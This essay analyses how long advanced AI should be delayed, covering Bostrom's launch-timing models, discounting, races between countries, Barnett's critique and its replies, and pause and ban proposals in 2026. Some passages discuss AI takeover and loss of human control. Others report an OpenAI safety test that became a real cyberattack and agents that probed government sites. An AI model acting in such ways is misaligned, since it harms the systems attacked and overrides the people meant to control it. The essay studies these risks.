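| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
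| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14 | 18 | 14 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 36 | 22 | 16 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The optimal delay is short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done, and it can also be short when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves too little. It is longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but real.

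### Discounting and a better life

Bostrom then adds a pure discount rate, ρ, and lets the quality of life rise from q₀ before the launch to q₁ after it. The threshold becomes

P = [m₀ + ρ − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ)]/(m₀ + ρ + s).

The next table shows the best wait, in years, for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Discount rate | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
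|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 5.7 | 2.4 |

Discounting lengthens the wait if AI only extends life, since most of the extra years are centuries away and count for little. If AI also makes life much better, discounting shortens the wait, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon. In this example, the wait at a 3 percent discount rate never falls below about 3.6 years, however good life becomes, because people still have to survive the launch to benefit.

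Bostrom also allows for people who value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth. He uses the same kind of curve as Jones, but applies it to years of life instead of consumption and sets γ to 0.26. With a discount rate of 3 percent and life twice as good, the wait in the example rises from 6.7 to about 8.4 years. This curve rises without limit, which helps explain why the people in Bostrom's model accept much more risk than those in Jones's model with γ at 2.

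### Pausing at the last stage

Safety progress probably won't be steady. Bostrom expects it to be moderate before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because researchers can't yet study the system itself. Once they can, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and eventually a long period of very slow improvement.

The stopping rule shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the risk is 50 percent when AGI arrives, falls at a rate of 100 percent a year for six months, and then falls at only 2 percent a year. During the first six months, the threshold for launching is about 2 percent, so waiting is clearly right. After six months, the risk is 30 percent but the threshold has risen to 54 percent, so launching then is best for existing people. Reducing the risk to 5 percent would take another 90 years, and nine in ten of those people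 would die before then.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to speed up the arrival of AGI and then pause for months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry depends on safety research becoming much more productive once AGI exists, and nobody can yet check whether it will.

Changes in ordinary mortality also affect the best wait. In the example with a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good, doubling mortality before the launch shortens the wait from 6.7 to 3.4 years. If other medicine had already made everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the wait would be 14 years. Bostrom also considers a case in which age-related decline slows by 90 percent within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year wait as would now die during a wait of less than ten years.

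Using test results to decide when to launch can work better than any date fixed in advance. In another version of the model, the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, and researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its risk at that point. At the first test the average risk is 40 percent, which drops to 24 percent after a pass and rises to 64 percent after a fail. The best policy launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if decision-makers act on the results.

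The best launch date differs from person to person, even with the same estimate of the risk. In the basic example, someone with ten years left to live does best if the launch is delayed by about four months, and someone with 60 years left does best if it is delayed by almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favor an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people generally have less to lose and less time to wait.

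### Pauses that leave the danger in place

In most of Bostrom's models, AI does no harm before launch. He also considers that nearly finished systems could make the wait more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes the risk during a pause in its basic calculation. A laboratory that pauses still runs some risk each month, then resumes the same path of capabilities. If safety research achieves nothing during the pause, the pause only adds months of risk.

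Suppose the laboratory's current risk is 0.1 percent a month, and the risks still ahead total 30 percent. A short pause reduces total risk only if each month of research removes more than 1/300 of the risk ahead. That threshold is low if the worst dangers are still to come, but it would be higher if the laboratory had already passed most of them.

Competition can prevent a worthwhile delay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two countries that weigh the safety they gain by waiting against the prize for being first. In a simple example, winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 10, and a catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing. The risk of catastrophe is 50 percent now and will be 45 percent in a year. Launching now has an expected value of 50, while waiting has an expected value of 55 if the rival also waits but only 5 if it doesn't. A country does better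 by launching now if it sees more than a 10 percent chance of the rival going first, even though both countries would be better off if both waited.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates how long a leader could pause alone. It finds that a leader six months ahead of its rival would lose its place after pausing for about 12 months, whether full-speed development takes 18 months or 36. The result is weak evidence for the 12-month figure, because a 12-month catch-up time is one of the model's inputs.

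The number of competitors and the rules they face can also change how dangerous AI is at launch. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), developers divide their effort between speed and safety, and the risk depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on the technology. The race would then partly determine what Binder and Bostrom call P and s, so nobody could fix them in advance and then calculate a date.

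### Why the waits range from zero to millions of years

The stopping rule can be used to compare different views of how much is lost by delaying. The table starts with a launch risk of 50 percent. It assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk, except in the first row, where it instead reduces mortality as Bostrom supposes.

| Main cost of waiting | Loss per year | Wait if launch risk falls at 10% a year | Wait if it falls by one part in a million a year |
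|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of existing people | 2.5% | 9.5 years | 0 |
| Extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 39 years | 0 |
| Natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year | 0.0001% | 107 years | 0 |
| Lost time in a billion-year future | 0.0000001% | 177 years | 6.2 million years |

When safety improves quickly, the best waiting time varies much less than the yearly loss from delay. The yearly loss in the first row is 25 million times as large as in the last, but the wait is only about 19 times shorter. The risk halves about every seven years, so even someone who cares only about the distant future soon has little to gain from waiting longer.

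Waiting millions of years is right only if safety improves extremely slowly and almost nothing else goes wrong. Adding a natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year cuts the best wait from 6.2 million years to zero. Bostrom's earlier figure of 10 million years is the longest delay that a one-percentage-point gain in safety could justify, not a recommendation to wait that long.

The models also differ in what happens during a delay. Binder and Bostrom assume that safety research continues while the launch is delayed. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, halting technology also halts the progress that would make the world safer. A delay that also stops safety progress therefore has no benefit in either kind of model.

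No model can predict how fast safety would improve, and the effect of a wrong guess depends on whose interests are counted. If halting AI development also slowed safety research, so that the launch risk fell at 2 percent a year instead of 10, the best delay for people alive today would drop from 9.5 years to zero. For humanity as a whole, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, it would rise from 39 years to about 118.

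## What this implies for arguments about delaying AI

The long-run argument for delaying AI has three premises:

1. A delay of a few years or decades costs only a tiny share of the value of the long-run future. This depends on the growth model.
2. The delay lowers the chance of a permanent catastrophe by more than that share. This depends on how people use the extra time and on what their rivals do.
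3. Effects on the long-run future outweigh effects on people alive today. This depends on ethics and on whether anyone can predict such distant effects.

If value stays level for a billion years until a fixed end, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of total value. If value instead grew by 2 percent a year until a fixed end, the same delay would lose 18 percent. The delay would then be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of survival by more than a fifth, for example from 50 to over 61 percent. Physical limits rule out such growth over a billion years, so the loss from delay is tiny unless civilisation ends while it is still growing quickly.

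### Why a low cost does not favour waiting

If arriving ten years late loses one part in 100 million, arriving ten years early gains about as little. The small loss from delay therefore implies only that the date hardly matters. Someone who accepts this and has no view about risk should be almost indifferent between speeding AI up and slowing it down.

The case for delay must therefore come from its net effect on risk. Suppose a ten-year delay lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, but also exposes the world to ten more years of other extinction risks that safe AI would have ended. If those other risks are 0.1 percent a year, they cancel the gain almost exactly. If they are 0.2 percent a year, the delay lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, which is a million times as bad as the lost time.

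The growth curve over the next billion years matters only to people who give weight to the distant future. For everyone else, the main harm of delaying AI is the number of people who die before it arrives.

### Predicting effects over a billion years

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, denies that the long-run future should decide whether to delay AI. Experts with plenty of data disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, so he thinks nobody can credibly say what an AI policy will do over billions of years. He adds that people would not accept a devastating war because of a calculation that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years. He judges AI by its effects on people alive today, and expects it to bring faster medical progress and much greater prosperity.

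The long-run effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of most other events because extinction is irreversible. If everyone dies this century, there will be no humans in the year 1,000,000, and we can know this without forecasting the politics of that time.

Charlie Guthmann, a reader who replied to the essay, objected that Barnett can't claim not to know the harms and then treat the benefits as guaranteed. The benefits are easier to predict because they are closer in time. But another reader, Vasco Grilo, who broadly agrees with Barnett, suggests that how far ahead we can predict depends on how much the world changes. If economic growth became ten times as fast, he would expect useful prediction to reach only a few years ahead instead of a few decades. In that case, fast growth would make AI's benefits harder to predict too.

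### If AI replaced humanity

An asteroid that destroyed all complex life on Earth would leave nobody to settle space, whereas Barnett points out that AI systems that killed everyone could build their own civilisation and spread to other stars. He would consider human extinction by AI an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but he does not think it would prevent the astronomical number of future lives in Bostrom's 2003 argument.

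This objection doesn't cover every danger from AI. Toby Tremlett replied that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could maintain themselves. The power plants would then fail, and no AI civilisation would follow.

David Denkenberger replied that Barnett's argument works only if a future run by AI is worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans, because any noticeable difference, multiplied over the whole future, would be enormous. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover today may only postpone the loss of human control, in which case the gain would be brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger also thinks humans will probably lose control eventually, but he argues that the stakes would be astronomical even if this were 99.9999999 percent certain.

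How long a delay is justified depends heavily on whether the effect lasts. Suppose a future run by humans is worth 10 percent more than one run by AI, and a delay lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point. The table shows how long a delay this would justify on a billion-year plateau.

| Chance that avoiding a takeover now leads to lasting human control | Longest worthwhile delay |
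|---|---|
| 100% | 1 million years |
| 1% | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 years |
| 1 in a billion | 9 hours |

Denkenberger is right that even a small chance of lasting human control can justify a long delay, but his most extreme figure, one in a billion, is too low to justify one. Although the number of future lives at stake is still huge at that probability, a ten-year delay loses 10,000 times as much value as it gains.

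The calculation also assumes that a human future would be better than an AI one. Barnett has argued elsewhere that people who make the usual case for delay assume this because they prefer the human species. Someone who cares impartially about well-being should value it equally in people and machines, and many supporters of delay hold theories under which AI systems could be conscious. He claims only that nobody has given good evidence that AI would do worse than humans, not that it would do better.

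His critics reply that AI systems willing to kill everyone probably wouldn't care about much that humans value. They might also have very different minds. Dylan Richardson suggests that their experiences might begin and end with each task, and they might never build a civilisation.

Not knowing which future is better can be a reason to wait. Suppose a future run by AI is equally likely to be worthless or twice as good as a human one, so the two have the same expected value. If ten years of research could reveal which, people could hand over control only in the good case, and the expected value would be 50 percent higher. This argument holds only if research can answer the question and humans still have the choice afterwards, and both are doubtful.

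### Close to a billion lives

Barnett estimates that delaying AI by ten years would lead to nearly a billion deaths from diseases and ageing that AI might have cured. This looks too high. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million in ten years, and AI would not prevent all of them. The loss from a delay would still be immense if AI could prevent only half of these deaths.

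If cures follow AI by a fixed lag, delaying AI by ten years delays the cures by ten years, however long the lag is. Guthmann points out that a new drug takes at least seven years to win approval, so AI that arrived in 2030 would not make much difference to medicine until the early 2040s. With the same lag, AI that arrived in 2040 would not make much difference until the early 2050s. The delay would do less harm only if something else, such as a shortage of laboratories, would have held the cures back anyway.

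Another reader, Guy Raveh, hoped to avoid the trade-off by speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down general-purpose AI. Barnett doubts this would work. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they also required other industries, including large liquid helium plants. He expects general-purpose AI to do far more for health because it can help build whole industries, and he thinks the same abilities make it dangerous.

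Barnett accepts some delays. He would wait one year to reduce extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not ten years to reduce it by one. With eight billion people alive, the one-year delay prevents 800 million expected deaths and allows at most 62 million that AI would have prevented. For the ten-year delay, the figures are 80 million and up to 620 million. If we count only the deaths of existing people and assume that AI would prevent them all, waiting is worthwhile when each year of delay cuts extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. For someone who counts a whole billion-year future, the threshold is almost eight million times lower.

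Barnett thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would not make it much safer. Planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. The reader titotal agrees that people learn this way, but points out that this is harder when a technology changes very quickly, which is a reason not to accelerate. The comparison also works only for failures that leave someone to learn from them, which excludes an AI system killing everyone.

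In January 2026, Barnett wrote that current AI models appeared to be genuinely ethical in the vast majority of interactions. Liu (2026) reports in *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* that in July, an OpenAI safety test turned into a real cyberattack on the software platform Hugging Face. One such incident is compatible with good behaviour in most interactions, but it suggests that rare failures can be serious. OpenAI responded with a monitoring system designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. This is the sort of learning from experience that Barnett describes, but OpenAI also stopped some of its training while it made the changes.

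### Whether existing people are the right standard

Bostrom's 2026 paper, which typically favours waits of less than ten years, also counts only people alive today. In a reply titled *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means advancing a bold claim but retreating to a modest one when challenged. If critics call the advice reckless, Bostrom can say he was only working out what follows from one ethical view.

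Bostrom states this limit in a preface, where he says that he had planned a second analysis of extinction risk for all generations, and that choosing the best date overall would require considering other important factors. But he opens the abstract by comparing superintelligence to risky surgery, without restricting the comparison to any ethical view. A policymaker could easily take the conclusions as general advice, as Häggström fears.

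Häggström also doubts that the calculations reflect what existing people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of everyone dying in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Many care about their children and humanity's survival, and those wishes can carry weight even if only existing people count.

Concern for humanity's survival can change the result considerably. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching at once is better than never launching if the risk is below 97 percent. That limit falls to 49 percent if each person values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 years of their own life, and to 10 percent if they value it as much as about 12,200 years. The limit stays high because the model treats every extra year of life as equally valuable, which may poorly describe how people think about living for centuries.

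Average life expectancy also doesn't measure how the years are shared. Killing 97 percent of people to give everyone else 1,400 more years would raise the average from 40 years to 42, but almost everyone would consider it monstrous. A gamble with the same odds for everyone is less unfair, but it still needs some justification to those who don't want to take part. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

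Bostrom has replied to similar critics that philosophers often explore a view without endorsing it. He adds that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on future generations. This is true, but giving future generations less weight is very different from giving them none. Governments plan for climate change over many decades and for nuclear waste over centuries, and few politicians would be indifferent to human extinction even if everyone now alive could live out a happy life first.

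### Proposals and forecasts in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI developed at full speed to take about 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually every mental task. A one-year pause would make that period two-thirds longer.

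Companies have already tried short pauses. Liu reports that in August, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (KQED) describes a second pause in September. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

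Other proposals would slow AI down for longer. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for slower improvement in AI so that work on preventing its dangers can keep up, which he thinks could gain a year or two. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new level of ability. The limits would change over time, which Downes (2026) considers a fancy way of saying that there are none.

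The table compares several delays. It assumes that AI would prevent all deaths as soon as it arrived, so the last two columns are upper limits.

| Delay | Share of a billion-year future lost | Deaths during the delay | Fall in extinction risk that would save as many existing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, as in OpenAI's August pause | 0.000000004% | 2.4 million | 0.03 points |
| One year | 0.0000001% | 62 million | 0.8 points |
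| Two years, Amodei's upper figure | 0.0000002% | 124 million | 1.6 points |
| Three years, the longer of two joint pauses in *Agreements Have a Clock* | 0.0000003% | 186 million | 2.3 points |

All four delays are negligible next to the 10 million years that Bostrom would once have accepted to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. They are also short enough to benefit existing people if the risk is high and falls quickly.

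The timing of a pause may matter as much as its length. In *Import AI 445*, Clark summarises Bostrom's worries that an early pause might achieve little and discredit the idea of pausing, leave behind bad regulations, or exempt the military and so give it sole access to powerful AI. Bostrom would rather pause just before full deployment. Clark notes that critics might compare this to catching a falling knife, because a pause that comes slightly too late is useless. If the most dangerous period lasts only 18 months, a pause that starts six months late would miss a third of it.

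### A ban with no end date

Some people want to stop superintelligence altogether. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a US bill, introduced in September, that would ban it permanently. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) made a similar appeal to all governments on the same day.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and they propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom notes that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest using genetic engineering to create exceptionally intelligent people who could help build it safely.

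A permanent ban on AI could lose far more value than a delay, which would lose only a tiny amount. Suppose safe AI would raise value per year to 1,000 times its present level, and without AI it would stay where it is. A permanent ban would then lose 99.9 percent of the future's value, so it would be right only if building AI had a greater than 99.9 percent chance of ending civilisation.

A ban that people could later lift is easier to defend. If it would reduce the risk from 50 to 40 percent before it ended, it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of its never ending was below about 17 percent. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could accept a much higher chance. If a ban would cut the risk from 99 to 50 percent, the limit would be about 98 percent. For the long-run future, having a workable way to end the ban matters far more than whether it lasts five or fifty years.

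### What would change each side's conclusion

Evidence about how much a year of delay improves safety could change minds on both sides. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of leading to a permanent loss of human control. Under the safer plan, the company first devotes all its computing power to safety research for a period. The company's computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts a year late, it can follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety.

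Such a plan reduces the risk to 8 percent while delaying every stage of development by no more than a year. If losing control would kill everyone, that reduction is more than 80 times what is needed to make a one-year delay worthwhile for existing people. But these figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can keep the monthly risk below the chosen limit without a delay of more than a year.

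Whether delay is worthwhile also depends on the starting risk. If the total risk from AI is below 0.8 percent, a one-year delay does existing people more harm than good, even if it makes AI perfectly safe. Barnett's position is close to this. Someone who counts the long-run future could still favour delay at a far lower risk. Grilo puts the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million. If the plateau lasts a billion years, eliminating even that risk would be worth a 100-year delay.

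The details of a pause determine whether it reduces the risk at all. The AI Futures Project lists four options:

- stop improving the most advanced models and use all computing power to serve customers
- reserve minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research
- allow AI research only with models that are, for example, nine months out of date
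- limit the existential risk from each company to, say, 1 percent a month.

If a company only serves customers during a pause, it does no safety research, so its later models are no safer unless others do the work. A risk limit of 1 percent per month still allows a total risk of 26 percent over 30 months. If one country pauses alone and its closest rival catches up in about 12 months, as estimated earlier, a longer pause might change who builds advanced AI first without delaying it much.

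Delay also affects people differently, because the old and ill have less time to wait for AI's benefits than the young. The median person is a little over 30, so most people could lose decades of life if AI arrives before it is safe.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive also affect who loses from a delay. If it arrives by 2028, nearly everyone alive today could benefit, so they would lose a great deal from a delay. If it would not arrive until 2100 even without a delay, only about 16 percent of them would still be alive at the death rate Bostrom assumes, and most of the loss would fall on people not yet born. Forecasts of an early arrival therefore strengthen the case for speed on behalf of people alive today. They barely affect the value of the long-run future, because the 72 years between those dates are only 0.000007 percent of a billion years.
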